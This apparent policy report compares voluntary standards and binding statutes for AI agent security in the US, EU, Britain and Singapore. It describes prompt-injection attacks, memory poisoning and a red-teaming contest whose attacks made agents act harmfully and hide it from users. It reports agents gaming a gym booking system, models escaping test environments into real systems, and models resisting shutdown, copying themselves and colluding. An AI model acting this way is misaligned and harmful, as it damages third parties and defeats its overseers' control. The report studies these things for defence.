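# Voluntary standards and binding law for the security of AI agents: a comparison across jurisdictions

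## What agent security covers and how a standard differs from a statute

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as browsers, code and accounts. Companies and public bodies now let agents answer mail, write software, approve purchases and look after computer networks. Because an agent acts on other computers, including other people's, a fault in one agent can become a security incident in several countries at once. Governments respond with voluntary standards, binding statutes or, in many cases, both. A voluntary standard is a published specification or guideline that no law requires anyone to follow. A binding statute imposes duties on named parties and penalties for breach.

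### Agents and the ways they go wrong

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes an agent as having two main parts in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). The first is one or more generative AI models. The second is "scaffolding", the ordinary software that connects the model to tools and lets it choose what to do with them. The company that trains the model is the developer, and the organisation that uses the agent in its own business is the deployer. These are often different firms, and a third firm may have built the tools.

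A trick that gets a chatbot to produce bad text may lead an agent to delete a file or make a payment before anyone checks. Zhang, Li and colleagues argue in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) that defences built for systems that only take in and return text do not transfer directly to systems that act. Agent security therefore covers protecting the agent from hijacking and misuse, and protecting other people's systems from an agent that can reach them.

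Incidents divide in roughly the same way. In some, an outsider hijacks the agent, while in others the agent goes beyond its task and enters or alters a system without authorization, even though nobody has tampered with it. The Australian press reported a small example of the second kind in August 2026. An AI assistant that booked gym classes made unapproved changes in the gym's booking system to reserve places earlier than the rules allowed. It also took another customer off a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's signals-intelligence and cyber-security agency, classed this as specification gaming, which means reaching a goal in a way that the person who set it never wanted. A criminal who uses an agent to attack a target poses a different problem, closer to ordinary hacking with a new tool, and NIST excluded it from its notice.

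Hijacking often begins with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads so that the agent will follow them. For example, an office assistant might sort a manager's inbox and file invoices. A stranger sends an email that looks like a supplier's query but also contains an order to forward last month's invoices to an outside address, written in white on a white background so the manager won't see it. The assistant may obey, because the manager's instructions and the stranger's email both reach the model as text. Well-built older software keeps instructions separate from data, so a database treats whatever a customer types as data. Mostafavi argues in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of 206 studies and standards, that agents lose this separation because ordinary language serves as the data, the program logic and the channel between components.

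Once the stranger has a foothold, the same assistant can go wrong in other ways. Tool misuse means using a legitimate tool for an illegitimate purpose, as when an assistant with permission to send mail sends it to a thief. Memory poisoning plants a false record in whatever the agent stores between sessions. If the stranger's email causes the assistant to record that a supplier has changed banks, the assistant may pay the wrong account weeks later. Stolen credentials let an attacker act in the agent's name without having to trick it, because agents prove who they are to other services with secret keys or tokens that anyone holding them can use.

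How far the damage from an attack spreads depends mostly on what the deployer allowed the agent to access. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes a purchasing agent with broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent relies on, gains the agent's privileges, and then rewrites contracts and approves payments. This triggers no alarms because the logs attribute every action to a trusted agent. The agencies advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk tasks and never to give them unrestricted access. Ignoring this advice does not in itself break any law.

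### Who writes standards and who makes statutes

According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), any standard for AI security has to settle what needs protection, against which threats, and how much protection is enough in a given setting. Several kinds of organization try to settle these questions, and they reach agreement in different ways. A national institute such as NIST publishes a draft, accepts comments from anyone, and revises it, keeping control of the text throughout. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, works through committees of its members, most of them companies, and puts a full European Standard to a vote of national standards bodies. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI in which each country has one vote. A draft international standard passes if two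 thirds of the participating members approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.

Industry groups also write standards, usually for their own members and customers. The AIUC-1 Consortium has a standard for certifying AI agents, which *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes as six families of controls (data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, society) with cross-references to the NIST and ISO documents. A firm undergoes the checks only if it wants the certificate, and can otherwise ignore the standard.

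Unlike a voluntary standard, a statute binds everyone it covers, including companies that lobbied against it. A legislature debates the text and votes on it, and an authority then supervises compliance. The authority can demand documents, investigate, order changes and impose fines, and firms can contest its decisions in court. Passing a statute and phasing in its duties takes time. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, was proposed in April 2021 and entered into force in August 2024, with its duties due to start in stages over the following three years (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

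Several kinds of instrument fall between a voluntary standard and a statute. One is the code of practice, which spells out how to meet a duty or principle and which firms may choose to sign or follow. Some codes stand alone. Others are tied to a statute, like the code for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, which took nine months and more than a thousand participants to write. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 developers that have signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta has refused, but the Act still applies to it, and it must show in some other way that it complies.

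A harmonised standard is a European standard that a standards body writes at the European Commission's request and that the Commission then cites in the EU's Official Journal in support of a law. Nobody has to use it, but a product that meets it has a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume that it meets the legal requirement the standard covers. A firm that doesn't use the standard has to prove compliance another way, so the standard is less than fully voluntary in practice. A joint committee of the European bodies CEN and CENELEC does the drafting, and its members come largely from industry. Academics and civil-society groups may join, but few have the money or the staff. The Commission can issue its own binding specifications only if this process fails.

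Contracts can also make a standard binding. A hospital or a ministry buying an agent can name a standard in the purchase agreement, and an insurer can make it a condition of cover. Departing from the standard is then a breach of contract, and a court can award damages for it without a regulator's involvement. But a contract generally protects only those who signed it, and the gym member who lost a place on the waiting list had no agreement with the company behind the assistant.

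### Five questions for comparing them

The labels "voluntary" and "binding" hide a good deal of variety. Five questions bring it out:

1. Whom does the instrument bind? It may cover the developer, the deployer, both or neither. The makers of the tools that agents use are a common gap: Gardhouse and colleagues point out that many of them fall outside the AI Act's main categories.
2. What triggers a duty? The trigger may be the sale of a product, a model that passes a certain size, or a serious incident, which each law defines for itself. After an incident a notification deadline often applies, the time a law allows between becoming aware of the event and reporting it.
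3. What must the bound party do? Some instruments set a measurable task. Others call for "appropriate" measures and leave the firm to decide what those are.
4. Who checks? It may be the firm itself, an auditor whom the firm pays, or a public authority. A statute does not guarantee outside inspection. Under the AI Act providers mostly assess their own conformity before a product goes on sale.
5. What does failure cost? The price ranges from nothing, through a lost certificate or customer, to a fine or an order to take the product off the market.

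Under the AI Act, the duty to report a serious incident depends on a causal link between the system and the harm. That link is hard to establish for agents because the harm may come from the model, a tool, the permissions the deployer set, or all of them together, and the evidence may be spread over several firms.

### Whose agent was it?

Attribution means establishing which system carried out an act, who ran that system, and who is legally responsible for it. Investigators of ordinary hacking already distinguish these levels. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, an essay by Lin that predates today's agents, illustrates them with an invented case. A machine in Arkansas attacks a Defense Department computer in San Francisco without its owner's knowledge. George, a Chinese citizen, had broken into that machine from a computer in Greece. He belongs to a Russian crime group whose boss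 recently had dinner with a friend in Russian intelligence, who complained of trouble with activity at the San Francisco facility. Investigators could trace the attack to the machines in Arkansas and Greece, and then to George, but server logs alone will not establish who bears ultimate responsibility.

An agent makes each of these steps harder, beginning with tracing the system. Forensic work follows a chain of machines, each pointing to the next, but an agent need not run on a single machine. The model may run in a vendor's data centre and the scaffolding on the deployer's servers, while the agent starts sub-agents that disappear when their job is done. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a householder lets an assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and enlists other companies'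 agents. Three months later the FBI visits because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The small agents that probed the routers no longer exist, and nobody recognises the agent that approved the connection. Rerunning the job may not help, because the same prompt can produce different actions on different days.

The operator is harder to find because the evidence is split between the victim and the vendor that hosts the model. The victim sees what the agent did but not whose account was behind it, while the vendor has logs tied to accounts but cannot tell from an outside complaint which session did the damage. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) call this the agent attribution gap in *Who Owns This Agent?*. They cite the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by an agent that OpenAI was evaluating. Each company investigated the part it could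 see, and attribution came only when the two investigations were connected.

Chocron and colleagues propose planting a "canary" in something the agent will read, such as an odd reference code in a support message, and then having the vendor search a narrow window of its logs for that code. In their tests, this identified the session almost perfectly when the operator was not trying to hide. For operators who rewrite incoming text to strip out such markers, they use features of the content that the agent needs to do its job. The method depends on a vendor, so it doesn't work when someone runs a downloaded model on private hardware, which leaves no account or provider's log to search. Chocron and colleagues also concede that human attackers pose the same difficulty and that investigators can solve single cases by existing means, but they worry about the volume of cases.

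*Agents of Chaos* (2026) finds no clear answer, under current designs, to the question of who is legally responsible for an agent's actions. The candidates include the agent's owner, the user whose request triggered the action, the organisation that deployed the agent, and the developers of a framework that gave it unrestricted access to a computer's command line. Lin's essay treats attribution as mostly a matter of foul play and sets honest malfunctions aside. An agent that breaks into a system on its own initiative fits neither category well, because the intrusion is real but possibly no human intended it. Arbel and colleagues want the law at least to tie every act of an agent to a human principal, much as banks must know who their customers are, though they add that finding the principal does not decide whether that person is liable. Better monitoring alone will not identify the principal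 because, as *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) observes, one can watch an anonymous actor in perfect detail and "still have no defendant".

### The case for standards and the case for statutes

Advocates of voluntary standards argue first that an institute can revise a guideline without going back to parliament. Lawmakers wrote the AI Act before agents were in wide use, and Gardhouse and colleagues find that it fits them badly. Its rules on human oversight assume that a person can follow the system as it works and halt it in a safe state, which is difficult when an agent acts faster than anyone can read and some of its actions are irreversible. Institutes can also draw on people whom regulators struggle to hire. Senior technical posts at the EU's AI Office pay roughly $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $241,000 to $422,000 for senior experts in the European offices of the leading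 AI companies. Standards can also be adapted to different circumstances. *AI Integrity* (2026), which recommends voluntary NIST standards for the most advanced developers, proposes three levels of security based on how capable the likely attacker is, and predicts that shared baselines will raise defences across the industry without rigid mandates.

Another argument for voluntary standards, and perhaps the best one for agents, is that a company can follow the same standard in thirty countries without waiting for their legislatures to agree. At a 2026 summit on AI standards, Sara Rendtorff-Smith of the OECD warned that fragmentation raises compliance costs and creates barriers to deployment across borders, as White reports in *The interplay between AI standards, regulations*.

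Standards have a mixed record on speed, though. In Europe the AI Act came first, and the standards meant to explain its duties for high-risk systems were still outstanding in mid-2026. Their lateness was a main reason legislators postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028. A single institute can revise its guidance much more quickly than a large committee can agree on changes to a standard. The Australian-led guidance describes the relevant standards as immature. Another OECD speaker at the summit, Luis Aranda, complained that standards describe what good looks like but "don't tell you how to measure good".

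The argument for statutes is that they bind companies that would never adopt a standard voluntarily. An agent's mistakes often harm strangers, so a deployer can save money by granting loose permissions without bearing all of the resulting harm, while a more careful competitor spends more. Statutes also provide remedies that no standards body has. Depending on the provision, European authorities can fine a company, order it to withdraw a system, or have third parties cut off the interfaces through which people use it.

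Statutes can also compel a company to disclose information. European market-surveillance authorities may require documents, inspect premises without notice and, under certain conditions, examine source code. For agents, this power is probably the strongest point in favour of legislation, because the logs that connect an agent's act to an account usually belong to a vendor that has no contract with the victim and may have reasons not to disclose them. A voluntary standard can recommend that the vendor keep and share such logs, but it cannot force the vendor to hand them over.

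Using these powers requires staff, and the AI Office had about 125 in late 2025. They were spread over six units, only some of which enforce the rules that matter for agents. The AI Act also does not let an injured person sue under it. If an agent damages someone's system, that person must rely on another law or wait for the authority to act.

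## The US institute NIST and its voluntary standards for AI agents

The main US federal effort on agent security comes from NIST, an institute in the Department of Commerce that writes measurement standards and technical guidance. NIST cannot fine anyone, and other agencies handle enforcement. Until the autumn of 2026, its centre for advanced AI was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). An executive order of 29 September then told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI", as NIST notes in *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its recent papers refer to AI agents as "SI agents".

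### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST gave largely commercial reasons for it in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. Companies will be slow to adopt agents that they cannot rely on or connect to their other systems, and NIST also wants American firms to stay ahead.

*AI Agent Standards Initiative* (NIST, 2026) describes the initiative's three parts. The first covers standards. NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards, writes voluntary guidelines for industry to build on, and tries to keep American leadership in international standards bodies. The second supports open protocols, the shared rules by which agents find tools and exchange messages, and the National Science Foundation pays for security work on the open-source projects behind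 them. The third is research into how agents prove their identity, along with security tests that would let buyers compare products.

On 8 January, NIST published a request for information on how to measure and improve the security of AI agents in development and in use, and it accepted responses until 9 March. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a research and policy organization concerned with large-scale risks from AI, replied that guidance has to start from test results in which leading models resisted shutdown, copied themselves and colluded. NIST also scheduled listening sessions from April, but these were about obstacles to AI adoption in particular sectors, and security was only one of those obstacles.

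NIST's concept paper on agent identity, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), was open for comment from 5 February to 2 April and drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The paper consists mostly of questions from NIST's staff. They ask how a firm can give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do, how the agent's logs can resist tampering, how a firm can tie each act back to a person who authorized it, and what limits the damage once a prompt injection has succeeded. NIST plans to produce a practice guide, with a working example built in its own laboratory from commercial products.

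Booth and colleagues restrict the project to agents inside an enterprise that controls both the agents and the systems they access. A later phase may cover agents from untrusted outside sources. The restriction makes the project manageable, but an incident that crosses borders will usually involve an agent that the affected enterprise does not control.

### What NIST has finished and what is still draft

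NIST's most detailed guidance for agents will probably be a set of control overlays, which it has yet to write. They will draw on NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), known as SP 800-53, a catalogue of more than a thousand safeguards against threats including hostile attacks, human error and natural disasters. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, its writers select controls, modify them, add advice on applying them and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open. For example, one control tells an organization to disable expired accounts within a period it chooses. A day might be reasonable for an employee who has left, but an overlay could suggest minutes for an agent that existed to do a single task.

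NIST published a concept paper for the overlays in August 2025. The planned overlays include one for single agents and one for several agents working together. On 20 October 2026, NIST still listed both as proposed use cases. The only overlay text it had released was a discussion draft for predictive AI, the kind that scores loan applications. NIST (2026) circulated that draft before a workshop in January.

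The identity project has not produced its practice guide either. Its team has published two blog posts since the comment period closed, one in August and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) on 27 October. A companion document on protecting access tokens from theft was still a draft in August.

Two documents on incidents are final. One reports on a 14 May workshop where more than 400 people discussed how to handle AI incidents. It collects their views and sets no practices. In the bulletin announcing it, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST lists updating SP 800-61, its general guide to incident response, as future work.

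The other, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), is the most specific federal guidance so far. NIST wrote it with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and published it in October. That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all disclosed that models had escaped from test environments and broken into real organizations' systems (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

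The agencies' ten voluntary practices are mainly for companies that train or evaluate very capable agents, though deployers may use them too. The agencies advise developers to let an agent reach only approved network addresses, route that traffic through a monitored gateway, and assume that the agent will often find and exploit any misconfiguration. Developers should also have a way to cut an agent off quickly, and should rehearse using it. The agencies warn against relying only on other AI systems to watch the agent. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress in October that the industry does roughly this, because the volume of data leaves companies little alternative. According to Johnson, the agencies also want senior executives to decide personally whether to pause or restart a project.

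NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. An agent that obeys a prompt injection falls outside this definition because it has received an instruction, even though the instruction came from someone unauthorized. If a stranger's email causes an office assistant to forward invoices, the firm has an ordinary cybersecurity incident, and the relevant guide is the one that NIST has yet to update. The distinction is sensible in principle but hard to apply in practice, because a firm that discovers its assistant has been sending out invoices will often not know whether anyone instructed it to, and must respond before it finds out.

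### Giving an agent its own identity

A firm can apply much of the identity advice now, because it rests on standards that predate agents. The quickest way to set up the manager's office assistant is to give it the manager's password or a permanent key to the mail and accounting systems. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of NIST advise against both in *Back to the Future*, the August post, which draws on the comments NIST received.

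An AI agent that logs in with a manager's password appears in every log as the manager. If it deletes a contract, neither the firm nor the manager can prove whether the agent or the manager did it. Fisher and Galluzzo want each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and list of permissions, all tied to the person or system that operates it. The log can then record that the agent filed an invoice on the manager's behalf.

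A permanent key is easy to steal because firms tend to leave keys in configuration files and logs. The firm should issue short-lived tokens instead. OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets a phone app read someone's calendar without learning the password, can produce a token that expires soon, works with only one service and lists what its holder may do. Another standard requires the agent to prove, each time it uses the token, that it also holds a matching secret, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it.

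The firm then has to decide what goes on the list. This assistant needs to read one inbox and add files to one folder. It doesn't need to send mail outside the company or edit suppliers' bank details, so the firm withholds both permissions. If the stranger's hidden instruction arrives, the model may still follow it, but the mail server will reject the message. If an agent needs to make payments, newer extensions of OAuth can authorize only a particular transaction, such as one payment to one supplier up to a set amount.

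Many firms would rather have the manager approve each step. Fisher and Galluzzo are wary of this because an agent that asks for approval too often trains its user to grant it without reading. Attackers already exploit the same habit to defeat login checks, flooding people with approval requests until they tap "allow". They mention approving a plan of action in advance as one way to reduce the number of requests. For an agent that works on an employee's own computer, they also recommend a sandbox, a sealed-off area where the agent can run code without touching the rest of the machine.

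Some of this remains unsettled. Fisher and Galluzzo concede that an agent with strictly limited permissions may still look for a software flaw or a forgotten password that would give it more access. Standards for passing authority down a chain of agents, with each agent receiving less than the one before, are still in development. If a customer has shared a password with a personal agent, a shop can hardly tell the agent from the customer. The post also gives no figure for how long a token should last, so two firms could follow the advice and have quite different levels of protection.

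### The hijacking competition

Limited permissions matter because no developer has found a dependable way to make a model ignore hidden instructions. Some of the best public evidence comes from a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several leading developers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models over three weeks. They succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model.

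The organizers built 41 scenarios in which an agent used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. Each scenario had an innocent task and one place where an attacker could plausibly write something, such as a web advertisement or a comment in a code file. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. The attacker controls the text of a marketing message in the inbox and has to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In most scenarios, the attacker had to make the agent both take the harmful action and hide it from the user in its final reply. A program checked the action, and a second judge scored the reply.

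The share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant, if at all. Newer models have since replaced these, and Gray Swan has kept repeating the contest, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the developer Reflection.

The percentages count every attempt, including the many that participants abandoned without submitting them for judging. Of the 67,634 attacks they did submit, about one in eight succeeded. But participants could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that a real attacker would lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They did not study attackers who adapt over several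 turns, and they switched off step-by-step reasoning in most of the models for a fair comparison with those that lack it.

Even so, an attacker with a low success rate can still succeed by trying many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a 0.5% success rate, an attacker has a better than even chance of at least one success after 139 attempts and a 99% chance after about 920. At 8.5%, the chance passes 50% after eight attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since some scenarios were easier than others and a few skilled people achieved a large share of the successes. But successes continued at a fairly steady pace throughout the contest, and sending a thousand emails costs almost nothing.

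A standard therefore cannot guarantee that a conforming agent is safe from hijacking. It can require a developer to publish how often the agent was hijacked in testing, how much effort the attackers made and when the test took place, and to repeat the test when the model or the attacks change. Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier work in which new attacks broke defences with a reported attack success rate of zero, so an old certificate may be very weak evidence that an agent is secure.

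A standard can also require limits on what a hijacked agent can do, as in NIST's identity work. The contest exposed a gap in this approach too, because the organizers chose harmful actions that were close to the agent's assigned task. An assistant that sorts mail must be able to mark messages as read, so no sensible list of permissions would have prevented the missed contract deadline. A firm depends on logs, and on someone examining them, to detect this kind of harm, because the summary on the user's screen looks normal.

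### How a voluntary document becomes obligatory

No law specifically requires private firms to follow NIST's agent guidance. The same was once true of its general security documents, but many firms now have little choice but to follow them. The agent guidance could become similarly hard to avoid, in the same ways, once NIST finishes it.

Government purchasing is the strongest of them. A federal statute on information security makes SP 800-53 compulsory for civilian agencies, and cloud companies that sell to them must meet a selection of its controls. Defence contractors that handle sensitive information must meet SP 800-171, a shorter list that NIST derived from SP 800-53. They must also pass the requirement on to subcontractors who handle the same information, so a small engineering firm can be bound by it without dealing with the Pentagon directly.

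False statements about compliance can be expensive. The contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 out of a possible 110 under SP 800-171. A consultant later put the true figure at minus 142, but the company left the old score in place for almost a year. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the government's claims. In the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, Congress later directed the Pentagon to prepare security requirements for the AI it buys.

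Supervisors can apply pressure without citing NIST. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks, has issued a framework that its examiners can use to assess banks' AI, including agents. The framework covers cybersecurity, suppliers, human control and record-keeping (OCC, 2026). A bank under examination will find it hard to treat the framework as voluntary, and will ask the companies that sell it agents about the same topics.

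Private customers also write security standards into contracts, and insurers ask about safeguards before they issue a policy. A firm that answers falsely can lose its coverage. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the cyber policy of an electronics manufacturer, International Control Services, which had stated that it used multi-factor login when it largely did not. They agreed to rescind the policy, which left the manufacturer uninsured for an attack it had already suffered. Insurers could similarly ask whether a firm's AI agents have their own credentials.

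In a negligence suit, a standard can matter even if nobody agreed to it beforehand. An injured person must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and published guidance helps to show what reasonable care was. A firm that gave an agent an employee's password would have to explain why it ignored freely available NIST advice. A firm that followed common practice may still be found negligent. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry may lag behind what prudence requires. American courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss, however, which is an obstacle for many victims of agents.

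Several states limit the liability of firms that follow NIST guidance. Ohio's law, in force since November 2018, gives a business a defence against certain data-breach lawsuits if its security programme reasonably conforms to a framework the law recognizes, such as NIST's SP 800-53. Utah and Iowa adopted similar defences in 2021 and 2023. Connecticut's 2021 law only blocks punitive damages, and a Texas law in force since September 2025 does the same for businesses with fewer than 250 employees.

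These laws concern breaches of personal information, so they would not help a firm whose agent rewrote a gym's booking system. They also refer to general security frameworks, and no court has had to decide whether a firm could lose the defence by ignoring an overlay for agents. Texas has gone a little further with a separate AI statute, in effect since January 2026. It gives a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's risk profile for generative AI. But the statute mostly prohibits deliberate misuse and has little to do with agent security. The frontier AI laws of California and New York impose duties directly.

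### Speed and enforcement

Critics complain that NIST moves more slowly than the companies deploying agents, and the dates support this criticism. In a 2025 survey that Dziemian and colleagues cite, 62% of organizations were already experimenting with agents. In February 2026, NIST asked how to give an agent only the access it needs, and by late October it still had neither a practice guide nor an agent overlay to offer.

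NIST's defenders can reply that it publishes short documents quickly, as it did with the October practices soon after the summer's escapes. Fisher and Galluzzo would add that shared passwords, permanent keys and excessive permissions are decades-old mistakes with known remedies, so a firm that waits for the practice guide before fixing them is at fault. That is a good answer for identity but not for prompt injection, where no older standard contains a remedy that firms have neglected.

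The lack of enforcement is harder to excuse. The last three October practices concern contacting affected parties, notifying the government and informing the public, the steps a company has most reason to delay. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. Outside audits are also voluntary. The agencies recommend independent auditors, but the company chooses them, and Johnson reports complaints that OpenAI and Anthropic rely on a few small research organizations when they could hire established security firms.

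The case for leaving NIST without enforcement powers is that companies share information with it. Developers entered their models in a public contest to break them, and Gray Swan gave the full record of attacks to CAISI and its British counterpart. The developers might have hesitated if either body could have fined them for the results. On this view, NIST should provide knowledge and leave penalties to buyers, insurers and courts. Federal policy takes a similar approach. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, calls for a voluntary framework for working with AI developers, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

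That division of labour suits a company with demanding customers, but it helps much less when an agent damages the system of a third party, who has no contract to enforce and may never learn whom to sue.

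## Government codes without penalties in Britain and Singapore

Britain and Singapore also rely on documents that carry no penalties, but theirs are finished, and a firm can apply them to an agent now. Britain wrote a general code for the security of AI systems, which has since become a European standard, while Singapore wrote a framework specifically for agents.

### From British code to European standard

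Britain's code developed from guidelines for building AI systems securely, which the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in November 2023. Nineteen international partners endorsed the guidelines. The government then drafted a code and consulted on it from May to August 2024. According to the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), 80% of respondents endorsed the plan, and support for each principle ranged from 83% to 90%. People who respond to a consultation on AI security are probably keener on a code than most of the firms it is meant for.

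The government always meant to hand the text to ETSI, the European standards body, which first published it as a technical specification, TS 104 223. UKAuthority's *ETSI publishes principles for cyber security of AI* reports 13 principles and 72 more detailed provisions in it, the same totals as in the British code. After the usual vote of national standards bodies, ETSI then published it as a full European Standard, EN 304 223. Hall, in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, explains the process from the British government's side and notes that firms familiar with the specification would recognise the principles in the standard.

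| Date | Text | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2025 | Code of Practice | British government guidance |
| April 2025 | TS 104 223, version 1.1.1 | ETSI technical specification |
| September 2025 | EN 304 223, version 2.0.0 | Draft for comment and vote |
| 8 December 2025 | EN 304 223, version 2.1.1 | Adopted European Standard, the current edition |

National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standard (ETSI, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)*, 2026). The deadline does not require companies to adopt the standard. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) promotes the new status as a route to wider adoption and closer alignment with the EU's AI Act. But a European Standard is not automatically a harmonised standard, so meeting this one does not by itself give a product a presumption of conformity.

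The British government promised to update its own code to match the ETSI standard. In January, the trade association techUK expected the update "soon" (*ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, 2026), but in May the government's web page for the *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) still listed no changes since publication. A firm starting now should therefore work from the ETSI text.

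### "Shall" and "should"

The code assigns its principles to several groups. Developers create or adapt an AI model or system, system operators deploy one in their own infrastructure, and data custodians control the data a system uses. A firm that builds an office assistant on a model it bought may be all three. Eight of the 13 principles apply mainly to developers and operators, and three more apply mainly to all three groups. The documentation principle applies mainly to developers, and the principle on communicating with users and other affected people puts most of its duties on operators. Companies that sell models or components without developing or deploying them mostly fall outside the code.

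The principles cover a system from design to disposal. Before development, a firm trains its staff, analyses the threats and plans for human oversight. During development, it lists its assets, secures its infrastructure and suppliers, documents its data and prompts, and tests the system. Once the system is in use, the firm tells users how it handles their data and what may go wrong, installs security updates and monitors the system's behaviour. When the firm retires the system, it securely deletes the models and data.

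None of the provisions mentions agents, though several fit them well. Firms must limit an AI system's permissions on other systems to those it needs to function, and must assess the risk of granting them. An assistant that only files invoices, for example, should not be permitted to pay them. Firms must also have an incident plan and a published way for outsiders to report security flaws.

All of these use the word "shall", which marks a requirement, whereas "should" marks a recommendation. Nobody has to adopt the code, but a firm that claims to follow it has to meet every applicable "shall" and can skip any "should". Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain at least one "shall" and 23 contain only recommendations. ETSI uses the same verbs, and its drafting rules forbid "must" except in direct quotation. The distinction gains legal force when a customer writes the standard into a contract. Hall expects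 buyers to cite the standard in procurement and suppliers to use it as evidence in audits.

Some measures that matter a great deal for agents are only recommended. To conform, operators must log what the system and its users do, but they do not have to analyse the logs. They must also test the system before deployment, but they do not have to use independent testers.

The code is weakest in protecting people who have no contract with the firm. Developers and operators "should" support affected people during and after an incident, and they should agree on how to do so in their contracts with end-users. No provision requires a firm to report an incident to the government.

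### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecommunications and media and promotes the digital economy, issued the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. The digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched it at Davos on 22 January 2026. Her ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind. The framework covers any organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, whether it builds or buys them. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

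IMDA first advises firms to consider, when choosing a task for an agent, how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and how much sensitive data and outside material the agent would handle. Firms should then limit the agent's tools and access accordingly. An agent that reads strangers' emails and can also change supplier records needs many more restrictions than one that summarises public reports. IMDA also recommends giving each agent its own identity, linked to a responsible person or department. NIST's staff make a similar recommendation.

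In the framework's second part, IMDA wants firms to divide responsibility among managers, engineers, security staff and users before deployment, and to settle duties with outside suppliers in contracts. This helps after an incident, when a model supplier and a deployer might otherwise blame each other.

The third part, on technical controls, covers testing. Testers can judge a chatbot by its answers, but an agent may give a correct final answer after doing something forbidden. IMDA therefore advises firms to check whether an agent followed policy and called its tools correctly, as well as whether it finished the job. It also advises them to repeat tests, because an agent may behave differently on each run, and to test groups of agents together. Firms should then release the agent gradually and keep monitoring it. The fourth part deals with users, who should know what an agent may do and receive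 training in supervising it.

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA), a separate body, published more technical advice in October 2025, in a draft addendum on securing agents that supplements its 2024 guidelines on AI security. It took comments until the end of that year. Under the draft, a firm starts by mapping the agent's workflow. It marks each place where untrusted material enters, then traces how far that material can travel and what it could influence. For the office assistant, one such place is the inbox. If text from an email can reach a tool that edits bank details, the firm should put a barrier between the two, such as a check against the supplier's existing record.

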